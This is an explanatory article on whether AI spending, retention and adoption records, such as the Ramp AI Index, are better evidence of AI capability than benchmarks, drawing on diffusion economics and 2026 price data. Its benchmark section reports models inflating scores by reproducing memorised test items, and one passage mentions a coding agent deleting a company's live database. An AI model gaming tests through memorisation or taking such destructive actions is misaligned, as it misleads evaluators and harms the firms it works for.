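# Spending, churn and adoption data as evidence about real AI capability

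## What spending and usage figures are supposed to show

Companies that use artificial intelligence leave records such as invoices, licence purchases and renewals, cancelled subscriptions, budgets, and software logs of each request. Economists, investors and AI researchers use these records, usually alongside benchmarks, as evidence of how good AI systems are. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. In 2026 the two kinds of evidence did not fully agree.

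Benchmark scores kept rising. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Some companies that buy these models limited their spending while others increased it. In October 2026 Apple cut the daily AI allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026), while still encouraging staff to use AI more. Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, estimates Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. By the usual definition, this means that a group of customers pays roughly nine times what the same customers paid a year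 earlier. Large accounts dominate that average, because customers worth at least $100,000 a year brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue.

AI spending also varies widely between firms. Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, reports data from Ramp, a corporate card company, in which the median firm spends $11.38 per employee a month on AI and the top 1% spend $7,500. All of these firms could buy much the same models, so the capability of the models alone can't explain the gap.

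### Capability, usefulness, price and value

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, and benchmarks try to measure it. Usefulness is the value a buyer gets from the system in real work, after the costs of integrating it, checking its output and fixing its errors. A very capable system can still be less useful than its buyer expected. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

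The price of a product depends on competition and the supplier's costs as well as on what the product is worth to buyers. The value created is the gain left after everyone's costs, and the price determines how the buyer and supplier split it. If a supplier doubles its price and the customer keeps buying the same amount, revenue doubles even though the product is no more useful.

### Why people distrust benchmarks

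The most common complaint about benchmarks is that models have already seen the questions. Developers train models on text from much of the web, where benchmark questions circulate with their answers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and derived datasets soon after release. Even a benchmark with restricted access can reach the training data indirectly, for instance when one model is trained on another's output.

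*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of benchmark leakage. The researchers tested four public base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued through the test in order, writing out questions that weren't in its input and, in one case, reproducing a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, with their answers. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four to last.

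Marking every leaked item wrong is harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of them anyway. Two of the other models, from DeepSeek and Tencent, lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. So leakage is severe in some models and slight in others, and a buyer can't tell which from the published score alone. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also questions how much confidence scores deserve. The researchers deleted parts of test questions, reworded them and added noise, which should have lowered scores. Several models instead did better in some of these conditions than with the clean questions. The researchers suspect that fragments of the questions triggered memories of the test. They conclude that two similar scores can deserve quite different degrees of trust, but they don't propose giving up benchmarks.

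A developer can also tune a model towards a benchmark's style without training on its questions. One way to check for this is to alter familiar tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, solved 68.0% of 89 programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code, compared with 83.8% of the originals. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. A model that solves two thirds of the altered tasks still has real ability, but the original score overstated it.

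Leakage can't account for the whole rise in scores, either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and an open problem has no answer key to leak. Tests also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. The same announcement reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, so neither can register much further improvement. Scores also depend on the set-up, and a company would want to know which set-up its own installation will resemble. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built on abstract puzzles, the organisation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software around the model and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*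 (2026).

Benchmarks also cover some kinds of work much more than others. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, to a US government catalogue of occupations. The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They attribute the skew to benchmark builders preferring tasks that are easy to specify and mark. Epoch AI, which found that AI progress has sped up, similarly cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have seen the same acceleration.

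This preference for easy marking matters because in an office someone has to do the marking. A benchmark score leaves out the hour a lawyer spends reading a draft contract before sending it out. Most benchmarks also treat all errors alike. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) contrast a coding agent that deletes a company's live database with one that misspells a command, each of which counts as one failure under right-or-wrong scoring. They also object that benchmarks seldom repeat the same task often enough to show how much a model's answers vary. They gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 an identical statistical assignment twenty times. Eight of the programs were about as accurate as middling entries by human experts, three would not run, and two were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations. Much stronger models have since replaced that one, so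 the result is a poor guide to current products, but an average success rate would hide the same kind of spread in any model.

### Why payment looks like better evidence

Purchases are worth taking seriously as evidence of AI capability because a company that pays for a useless tool loses its own money. The company also tries the tool on its actual work, including the management and legal work that benchmarks neglect, and its staff spend time checking the output, whether or not anyone records that time.

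The underlying inference is what economists call revealed preference, which means working out what people value from what they choose and pay for rather than from what they say. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to study consumers without having to measure their satisfaction. If a shopper could afford either apples or pears and took the apples, the shopper preferred apples. The choice shows only the order of preference, not whether the shopper liked apples slightly more or strongly disliked pears.

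Applying this to companies buying AI assumes that the buyer is informed and chooses freely, and either assumption can fail. A firm can't know how often a new system will succeed on its invoices until it has tried it, so a first purchase is partly an experiment and reflects the firm's hope that the system will work. A firm might also take an AI product because it comes bundled with software it already needs, or because the chief executive has promised shareholders an AI strategy. It might keep one because of lock-in, where the cost of switching holds a buyer to a supplier it would not choose if it were starting again.

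For spending to show what a tool is worth, the payer also has to be the user. They are often the same person in a household, but in a company an engineer may run up a bill that the finance department pays, or a manager may buy licences for staff who never asked for them. Spending can therefore exceed what the users' work is worth, or fall short of it when a budget holder refuses a tool that would have paid for itself.

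### The buyer's rule

A simple sum shows how capability and price combine in a decision to buy. For a single task:

**net value = success rate × value of the task − checking cost − failure rate × repair cost − price**

Suppose a finished task is worth $20 to a firm and an AI system succeeds 70% of the time. An employee spends $4 worth of time checking each result, fixing each failure costs $6, and the supplier charges $1 per attempt. The expected gain before costs is 0.7 × $20, or $14. Subtracting $4 for checking, $1.80 for repairs (0.3 × $6) and the $1 price leaves $7.20 per attempt, so a buyer who believes these numbers should buy.

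| Case | Success rate | Repair cost | Price | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70% | $6 | $1 | $7.20 |
| More capable model | 80% | $6 | $1 | $9.80 |
| Higher price | 70% | $6 | $9 | −$0.80 |
| More damaging errors | 70% | $40 | $1 | −$3.00 |
| Slightly weaker, much cheaper model | 68% | $6 | $0.15 | $7.53 |

Raising the success rate to 80% lifts the net value to $9.80. Each extra percentage point is worth 26 cents, because a success brings in $20 and avoids a $6 repair. If the success rate stays at 70% but the price rises to $9, the gain becomes a loss of 80 cents. A sensible firm then stops buying, and an outsider who watched only its spending might conclude that the technology had failed, even though the model is as capable as before. The break-even success rate is about 42% at a price of $1 and about 73% at $9.

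Actual prices do move separately from capability. AI suppliers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it charged two and a half times as much per token as for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the two models scored the same on a broad index of tests. The new model used fewer tokens, but not few enough to offset the higher price. On coding, it used about a third as many tokens as its predecessor, so a task cost about as much as before, and it scored two points higher. Firms therefore had some reason to switch for writing software but little reason to switch for more general work.

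Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the broad index at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A firm that switched and kept its workload constant would have cut its bill by about 85% with no loss on that index. As the bottom row of the table shows, the rule also favours a cheap, weaker model if it is nearly as good at a routine task, however well the expensive one does on harder problems. The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* reports that large companies have begun to buy this way, sending only their hardest requests to the most expensive models.

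When the user isn't the payer, the price drops out of the user's sum. An engineer who never sees the $1 charge has reason to run the system on any task where the rest of the sum is above zero, even one worth only ten cents to the firm. A spending cap is a crude way to put the price back into the engineer's decision. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) describes workplaces where AI costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, roughly as one would expect if many employees didn't see the price.

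The rule leaves out the cost of integrating the system. If a firm spends $36,000 connecting it to its own software and gains $7.20 a task, it needs 5,000 tasks to recover that cost. This may be part of why a large firm and a small one can make different decisions about the same product.

A payment gives a lower bound on the value a buyer expects, assuming the buyer chooses freely and spends its own money. In the starting case, the buyer would have paid up to $8.20, but the supplier's books record only the $1 it paid. An outsider who sees that payment can infer that the buyer expected a benefit of at least $1, though the true figure may be many times higher. Under the same assumptions, a refusal to pay $9 gives an upper bound.

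Neither spending nor usage figures measure the value the buyer receives. If the system turns out to succeed 30% of the time instead of 70%, the firm loses $3.20 on each task, while the supplier still books $1. Until the firm notices and cancels, its spending looks identical to that of a satisfied customer. A customer's behavior after some months of use is therefore more informative than its first order, as long as leaving is easy.

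### The records

Suppliers sell AI to companies by the token or by the seat, a licence that lets one named employee use a product. Retention is the share of customers, or of revenue, that a supplier keeps over a period, and churn is the share it loses. Usage logs, also called telemetry, are a provider's or employer's records of who used a system, when, how much and for what.

The evidence from buyers and users consists of payment records, counts of seats bought and seats used, renewals and cancellations, company budgets and caps, usage logs, the choices of buyers who can switch models easily, and surveys of firms and workers. Controlled experiments, company results and evaluations built from real work tasks offer an independent check on all of it.

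## Why adoption can run ahead of usefulness or lag behind it

A high adoption rate, meaning that a large share of firms pay for AI or report using it, is evidence of usefulness only if firms adopt AI because it is useful. Economists have argued since the 1950s about when adoption works this way. Their best-known case is hybrid corn, which spread across American farms between the early 1930s and the late 1950s.

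### When adoption follows profit

Seed saved from a hybrid corn crop does badly the next year, so a farmer who wanted to keep growing hybrids had to buy new seed each year, much as a firm renews a software licence. The acreage planted with hybrids each year was therefore close to a record of renewals.

The economist Zvi Griliches, in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the figures for each state and farming district:

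**P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))**

P is the share of corn acreage under hybrids in year t, K is the ceiling the share approaches, b is the slope, and a moves the curve earlier or later. Adoption starts slowly, is fastest around the halfway point and flattens out near the ceiling. Griliches dated the origin of each curve to the year hybrids reached 10% of the area's corn acreage. With a slope of 1, hybrids went from 12% to 88% of acreage in four years, and with a slope of 0.5, they took eight. He then had to explain the origin, slope and ceiling for each area.

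*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) shows that profit explained much of the variation in all three. The origin depended mostly on suppliers. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and seed companies went first to the largest markets, so parts of Iowa reached 10% in 1936 and parts of Alabama only after 1948. Alabama's farmers had little chance to adopt sooner, because good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. An industry that buys little AI today may likewise not yet have a product that suits it.

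The slope of the adoption curve depended on how much farmers stood to gain. Hybrids outyielded ordinary corn by roughly 15 to 20% almost everywhere, but a 20% gain added ten bushels an acre where the usual yield was 50 and only four where it was 20. Farmers switched fastest where yields were high and farms planted many acres of corn. Griliches attributed this both to the larger reward and to the fact that, when harvests vary, it takes fewer trials to notice a large difference than a small one. The ceiling also depended on profit. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but in the low-yielding west of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota the share had settled at 30 to 60%, because hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

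Griliches's work makes about as strong a case as there is for reading adoption as evidence, because he had a measure of usefulness, bushels per acre, that didn't come from the adoption figures. Without such a measure, the argument is circular. Griliches came close to circular reasoning himself when he predicted that, wherever farmers seemed to have passed up a profit, closer study would show that the profit was smaller than it looked.

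In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, Sutch (2008) disputes this account of how hybrid corn adoption began. In Iowa's field trials from 1926 to 1933, hybrids beat ordinary corn by 9.3% on average. For a typical farmer, that meant fewer than four extra bushels an acre, worth less than $1.30 at the Depression price of 32 cents a bushel, while the seed cost about $3 an acre. On those figures, the first adopters lost money. Sutch attributes their purchases to promotion, above all by Henry Agard Wallace, who founded the leading hybrid seed company and kept a financial interest in it while he was US Secretary of Agriculture. In the drought of 1936, hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn in many parts of Iowa. The hybrid share of Iowa's corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points the next year, and better varieties kept it rising.

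Sutch's calculation depends heavily on the price of corn. At the late-1920s price of 80 to 85 cents a bushel, the extra corn would have roughly paid for seed at $3 an acre. The disputed purchases were also a small part of total adoption, since hybrids covered about 0.1% of the nation's corn acreage in 1933. Griliches's account of the main rise still holds. But if Sutch is right, promotion drove the earliest adoption and profit drove the rest, and the change isn't visible in the curve's shape. Sutch also points out that a model in which people simply copy their neighbours produces the same S-shaped curve.

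### Why useful technology can spread slowly

A firm often has to change how it works before a new technology helps it much. The economic historian Paul David made this argument about electricity in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article published after David's death, reports that only 3% of homes had electric lighting at the turn of the twentieth century, about twenty years after the light bulb was invented.

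Electricity was harder for factories to use well than for homes. Under steam power, certain machines had to stand near the engine, regardless of the order of the work. According to History News Network, owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else, and productivity barely improved. The gains came when they rebuilt factories on a single floor, arranged the machines in the order of the work and gave each worker a small motor to start and stop at will. Those workers then needed more training and different contracts. A survey that recorded only whether a factory used electricity would not have distinguished the two arrangements.

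*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models this pattern. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves ten of them from making its product to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls by about a tenth while the payroll stays the same, so the firm looks less productive. The ten have produced a better way of working, but the accounts don't record it as an asset. When they return to their old jobs and output rises past its previous level, the firm seems to have become more productive without investing anything. Measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

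For a single type of investment, the error in measured productivity growth is:

**true growth − measured growth = (v − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital stock)**

Here s is visible investment as a share of output, and v is the full value of what a firm builds for each dollar of visible investment. If every dollar spent on AI systems comes with two dollars of unrecorded training and redesign, v is 3. In that case, if visible investment is 1% of output and grows by 40% a year while the capital stock grows by 10%, official statistics understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.6 percentage points a year. Once investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, the statistics overstate productivity growth.

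Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate hidden investment from share prices. If investors value companies at more than their recorded assets, they attribute the excess to unrecorded investment or the cost of installing new equipment. After adjusting for the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, they estimate that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. The method assumes that share prices are right, which is a serious weakness during an AI boom, because any overvaluation caused by investors' excitement would be counted as hidden capital.

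The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a tool after a disappointing first year, but it doesn't justify expecting success, since a firm that reorganises itself around a useless tool would also have a disappointing first year.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the history of slow adoption to AI. They treat inventing better models, building products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate stages. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades even if models improve quickly. Habits, company structures and laws slow the later stages, and better models do little to change that.

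Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence concerns how deeply people use AI. In a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compared the finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI with an estimate that they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained its slower, more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. These figures are from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how much people use AI now, but they show that a technology can have many users who use it very little.

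The strongest reply is in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress. The group argues that the boldest users determine the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor draw their examples from the most cautious institutions. A hospital may take years to approve a program that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can start using ChatGPT right away without asking anyone. Because AI systems are general and respond much as a human assistant would, people can fit them into existing work with little preparation. The group also objects to measuring use in hours, since one short session can shape an important decision. It suggests that willingness to pay is a simpler measure of how much AI matters to its users.

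The two sides read the evidence on doctors differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The reply is persuasive about work that one person can do alone, such as drafting a letter or writing a program. It is weaker where the gain depends on other people changing what they do, as it did in the factories. It also suggests that company spending data can understate use, because a doctor's use of a personal account doesn't appear in the hospital's spending.

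Faster progress in AI hasn't settled the dispute. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows that a sharp break with the past, such as self-improving AI, could overturn the framework. The AI Futures Project expects such a break.

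### Why adoption can run ahead

Firms can also adopt a tool because other firms have. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. In what they called an information cascade, each newcomer sets aside its own evidence and copies those before it.

Suppose firms decide one after another whether to buy an AI tool that is useless. Beforehand, they think it equally likely to be useful or useless. Each firm runs a private test that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Each firm also sees what earlier firms decided, but not their test results, and follows its own test when the evidence is evenly balanced.

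The first firm has a 40% chance of a misleadingly good result, in which case it buys. The second firm has the same chance of the same bad luck. The chance that both tests mislead is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Now suppose the third firm's test correctly comes out bad. The firm infers from the two purchases that the earlier tests were good, and weighs two good results against its own bad one:

**chance the tool is useful = (0.6² × 0.4) / (0.6² × 0.4 + 0.4² × 0.6) = 0.6**

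The third firm therefore buys. It would have bought whatever its own test showed, so the fourth firm learns nothing from the purchase and faces the same calculation, as does every firm after it.

If the first two tests are both right (a chance of 0.36), every later firm declines. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next two firms start afresh. The chance that the firms eventually settle on the useless tool is therefore 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%, a little better than the 40% error rate of a firm deciding alone. But if 101 firms had shared their test results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. A thousand purchases in such a cascade therefore give an outsider only as much evidence as the results of two tests.

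A cascade is fragile for the same reason. If a single buyer publishes a bad result, the next firm whose own test is bad has two good results and two bad ones to weigh, including its own, so it follows its own test and declines. Cascades can also form against a useful tool, when two unlucky early tests lead everyone else to decline, and to an outside observer this would look like slow diffusion.

In the basic cascade model, firms decide once and learn nothing from using what they bought. Real firms learn from use, so cascades explain first purchases better than they explain renewals.

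Managers' concern for their careers can prolong a bad purchase. A manager who turns AI down while competitors buy it takes the blame alone if it proves important, while one who buys it can point to the competitors if it doesn't. Buying may therefore be safer for the manager even when the firm should expect to lose by it. A manager who has announced an AI strategy also has little reason to publish a bad result that would stop other firms from copying one another. Some employers have even set targets for how much their staff use AI.

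A firm can also sensibly buy a tool it expects to fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a tool will be worth $100,000 to a firm and an 80% chance that it will be worth nothing, and a $5,000 trial will show which. The trial has an expected gain of 0.2 × $100,000 − $5,000, or $15,000. If the firm had to commit $50,000 at the start, it would expect to lose $30,000 and should refuse. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of being able to wait and see before committing. If 100 such firms each bought a trial, the adoption rate would be 100%. About 80 of them would then cancel, even though none had made a mistake.

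Corn farmers behaved in much the same way. Griliches noted that almost none of them planted all their corn acreage with hybrids in the first year. Sutch reports that Wallace's company made the trial even cheaper by giving reluctant farmers free seed for half their acreage in return for half of any increase in the crop.

### What to look for after the first purchase

The explanations overlap at the moment of purchase and diverge later.

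| Why firms adopted | Renewals | Use within each firm | Likely turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool already pays | High, and highest where the gain is largest | Spreads to more tasks until the remaining ones don't pay | Levels off at a ceiling; falls if something better or cheaper appears |
| The tool will pay after reorganisation | Mixed at first, then high among firms that reorganised | Shallow for years, then deep in those firms | A late rise in output |
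| Firms copied one another | Low once they have judged the tool by using it | Stays shallow | Sudden reversal when bad results become public |
| Managers wanted to be seen adopting | High while AI is in fashion | Many licences, little voluntary use | Cuts when budgets tighten or the manager leaves |
| Firms bought cheap trials | Low overall, high among the firms it suits | Splits between heavy use and none | A wave of cancellations when trials end |

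Renewals alone can mislead, because a dissatisfied customer may renew to avoid the expense and disruption of switching. Depth of use is stronger evidence that a tool is useful, especially when staff choose it freely and use it for more kinds of work over time.

The hardest cases to tell apart are a useful tool that requires firms to reorganise and a useless one that firms bought by copying each other, because both bring shallow use and poor early returns. Comparing firms helps more than waiting for the average to improve. If the J-curve explanation is right, firms that retrained staff and redesigned their work should outperform similar firms that only bought licences. The firms that reorganised should do no better if the tool is useless, and may do worse because they spent more.

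When many firms start trials in the same year, a burst of cancellations can lower the overall retention rate the next year, even if the product is improving and its established customers are buying more. It is safer to group customers by when they joined and compare each group with earlier groups at the same point after joining.

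## Payment records: how many firms buy AI and how much they spend

The corporate card company Ramp publishes one of the few public records of what American companies pay for AI. Its monthly *Ramp AI Index* gives the share of its business customers that paid for AI and the amount they spent per employee. Spending per employee is a rough measure of how heavily firms use AI. In the autumn of 2026, journalists and investors cited the index as evidence that the AI boom was weakening.

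### How Ramp builds the index

The index draws on more than 85,000 US firms. When a firm buys something with a Ramp card or pays a bill through Ramp, it uploads the receipt or invoice. Ramp's software extracts each line, and Ramp uses those lines and the seller's name to decide whether the purchase was an AI product. Ramp needs the lines because some AI suppliers also sell other things. For example, a bill from Google might cover data storage, its Gemini models, or both. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts subscriptions to chatbots and coding agents, tokens that firms buy for their own software, and rented AI computing power.

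Ramp counts a firm as an adopter in any month it pays for AI. A 500-person firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as a firm where everyone uses AI all day, and a firm that forgot to cancel its subscription still counts. Taken literally, the rule would count a firm that pays annually in advance only in the month it pays. To calculate spending per employee, Ramp divides each firm's AI payments for the month by its number of employees, leaving out firms that paid nothing.

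The index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, so Ramp thinks it probably understates adoption. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that it also misses AI features built into other software. These gaps can be large. According to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*, Google's measured adoption rate rose from between 1 and 2% to about 4% in late 2025, when Ramp improved its tracking of firms that connect their own software to Google's models. Many firms that get Gemini at no extra charge with Google's office software still aren't counted.

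The makeup of Ramp's sample, by contrast, biases its adoption estimate upward. *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (Ramp, 2026) acknowledges that Ramp's customers are more "tech-forward" than typical American businesses. In September 2026, 79.9% of its customers in the information sector, which includes software, paid for AI, compared with 33.0% in accommodation and food. A sample with too many software companies therefore overstates the national rate, which partly explains why Ramp put adoption at 50.4% when a Census Bureau survey put it at 18.9%. The St. Louis Fed's summary still refers to "more than half of all businesses", but the figure is the share of Ramp's customers.

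Ramp also has a commercial interest in AI spending, because it sells a product for monitoring AI bills. The same spending report calls AI "the fastest-growing, most under-managed spend category". Ramp gains when finance departments worry about AI costs, whether or not the AI is any good, so its interest doesn't obviously favour the AI companies. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, has published several gloomy pieces about those companies. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check how Ramp classified the receipts, because they are private.

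### How many firms pay

The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose from 35% in March 2025 to 50.4% in March 2026, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that it reached 55.9% in September and 56.8% in October, the latest month covered.

The rise was interrupted in September 2025, when adoption fell by 0.7 percentage points to 43.8%, according to Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025). Adoption recovered to 44.8% in October, then levelled off at 45% in November, with slight declines in finance and technology. Ramp attributed the rapid growth earlier in 2025 to a big improvement in models, and thought the effect had faded. It expected growth to resume if models improved again, or if early adopters worked out the best uses and other firms copied them. By January 2026 adoption had reached a new high of 46.8%, according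 to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*.

Ramp's account treats adoption as a delayed measure of capability, and the timing is compatible with that. But Ramp named two possible causes of a recovery, and the recovery alone can't show which of them caused it. One flat month is also weak evidence, since the rate moved by −0.7 and +0.9 points in the two months before it. The rate is also a net figure, so it stays level whenever as many firms stop paying as start.

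Some of the later growth may reflect changes in the sample. Ramp described its data as covering more than 50,000 firms in the spring of 2026 and more than 85,000 in the autumn. If the adoption rate among the first 50,000 had stayed at 50.4% while 64% of 35,000 newcomers paid for AI, the overall rate would have risen to about 56%. That is an extreme case, and adoption probably did spread among existing customers, but tracking only the firms present throughout would give better evidence of how much.

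### A few firms spend most of the money

In September 2026, the median firm paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee. The median firm in the top 10% spent $813.43 per employee, and the median firm in the top 1% spent $9,567.53, about 610 times the overall median. If 55.9% of 85,000 firms pay for AI, the top 1% of them is about 475 firms.

Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, a figure presumably based on Ramp's own customers. Most of these heavy spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Total spending is therefore mostly evidence of how much well-funded technology companies value AI for writing software, and only weak evidence about law firms or restaurants. The heavy spenders also depend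 on similar investors, so a shortage of venture capital could make many of them cut their AI budgets at once, however good the models were.

The skew also means that the adoption rate and total spending can move in opposite directions. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) calculates that a top-1% firm with 100 employees spends about $957,000 a month, roughly as much as 600 median firms of the same size combined. If hundreds of small firms started buying AI in a month when one large customer cut back, the adoption rate would rise but total spending could fall.

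Spending also varies widely within firms. According to figures SaaStr cites from Anthropic's IPO filing, Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, averaged under $75 a month, while the top 5% of Claude Code users spent about twenty times as much. A firm's average of $15.70 per employee could come from a cheap subscription for everyone, or from a few programmers with large bills and colleagues who don't use AI.

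Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put July spending at $11.95 for the median firm and $7,400 for the top 1%, and Ramp's first figures for October were $16.32 and about $10,200. On these figures, both groups raised their spending by nearly 40% in three months, although Kharazian's description of growth outside the top 1% as "relatively sluggish" is accurate in dollars. Spending also appears to be growing beyond software. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of classified spending in October, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects much of this work to go to cheaper, faster models, in which case it will bring in less revenue than coding even if it is just as useful.

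### Why spending can stay flat while use grows

Spending is price multiplied by volume, so a change in spending can come from either. For percentage changes, the calculation is:

**(1 + change in spending) = (1 + change in price) × (1 + change in volume)**

Ramp has figures for both spending and volume from customers that connect their AI accounts to its monitoring product, who are somewhat more technical than the firms in the index as a whole. Between the week ending 25 September and the week ending 23 October 2026, these customers' spending on tokens rose 8.9% and their token use rose 37.1%. The average price per token therefore fell about 21% (1.089 / 1.371 = 0.794). At that lower price, volume had to rise 26% to keep spending level.

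Falling prices hide more growth in token use over longer periods. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. A firm with a fixed AI budget could therefore have bought 69% more tokens in September than in March, but its payment records would have shown no growth.

The same arithmetic can be applied to October, when total AI spending in the index rose by only 1.65%. If all of Ramp's customers had faced the 21% price fall, they would have bought about 28% more tokens. This is a rough estimate, because some of their spending goes on seats, which don't get cheaper when tokens do.

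Ramp also publishes a price series for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which fell by 26.8% over the same four weeks. Leaving out the other suppliers can't explain the difference, because those two companies accounted for over 95% of both spending and volume in each week. The two calculations must treat some tokens differently. We can be confident that the price fell by at least a fifth, but the exact figure is uncertain.

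The average price a firm pays per token can fall even if no supplier cuts its prices. Suppose a firm buys half its tokens from a model that costs $2 per million and half from one that costs $0.40, for an average of $1.20. If it shifts to buying 30% from the first model and 70% from the second, the average drops 27% to $0.88, with both prices unchanged. In 2026, some prices fell and some firms also shifted towards cheaper models. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and Kharazian told Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that some companies had set cheaper models as the default for their staff.

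Token volume doesn't measure finished work, either. An agent on a long task sends much of the same text to the model repeatedly, and suppliers usually charge less for text the model has recently processed. Ramp treats these "cached" tokens as a sign of agent use. A shift from chatbots to agents could therefore raise the token count and lower the average price, even if useful work grew much more slowly than 37%.

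Slower spending growth caused by falling prices hurts AI companies and their shareholders, but it isn't evidence that the models have become less useful.

### The August decline and what became of it

On 9 September 2026, Ramp announced that the top 1% of firms had cut their AI spending per employee by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. In Fortune the same day, Roytburg described their spending as "tapering off". Ramp's figures have since changed a lot.

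| Month (2026) | Earlier figures for the top 1% | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| July | $7,400, then $7,976 | $9,873 |
| August | $7,205 | $8,568 |
| September | $9,568 | about $9,360 |
| October | none | about $10,200 |

The latest July figure comes from SaaStr's account of Ramp's data, and the latest September figure is inferred from the 9% rise Kharazian reported for October. The revised numbers show a 13% fall in August, which is bigger than the fall first reported, but the revised August figure is still higher than the July figure investors first saw. Spending recovered most of the loss in September and passed July's peak in October. The September headlines were right that spending fell in August, but readers who took this for the start of a long decline were wrong.

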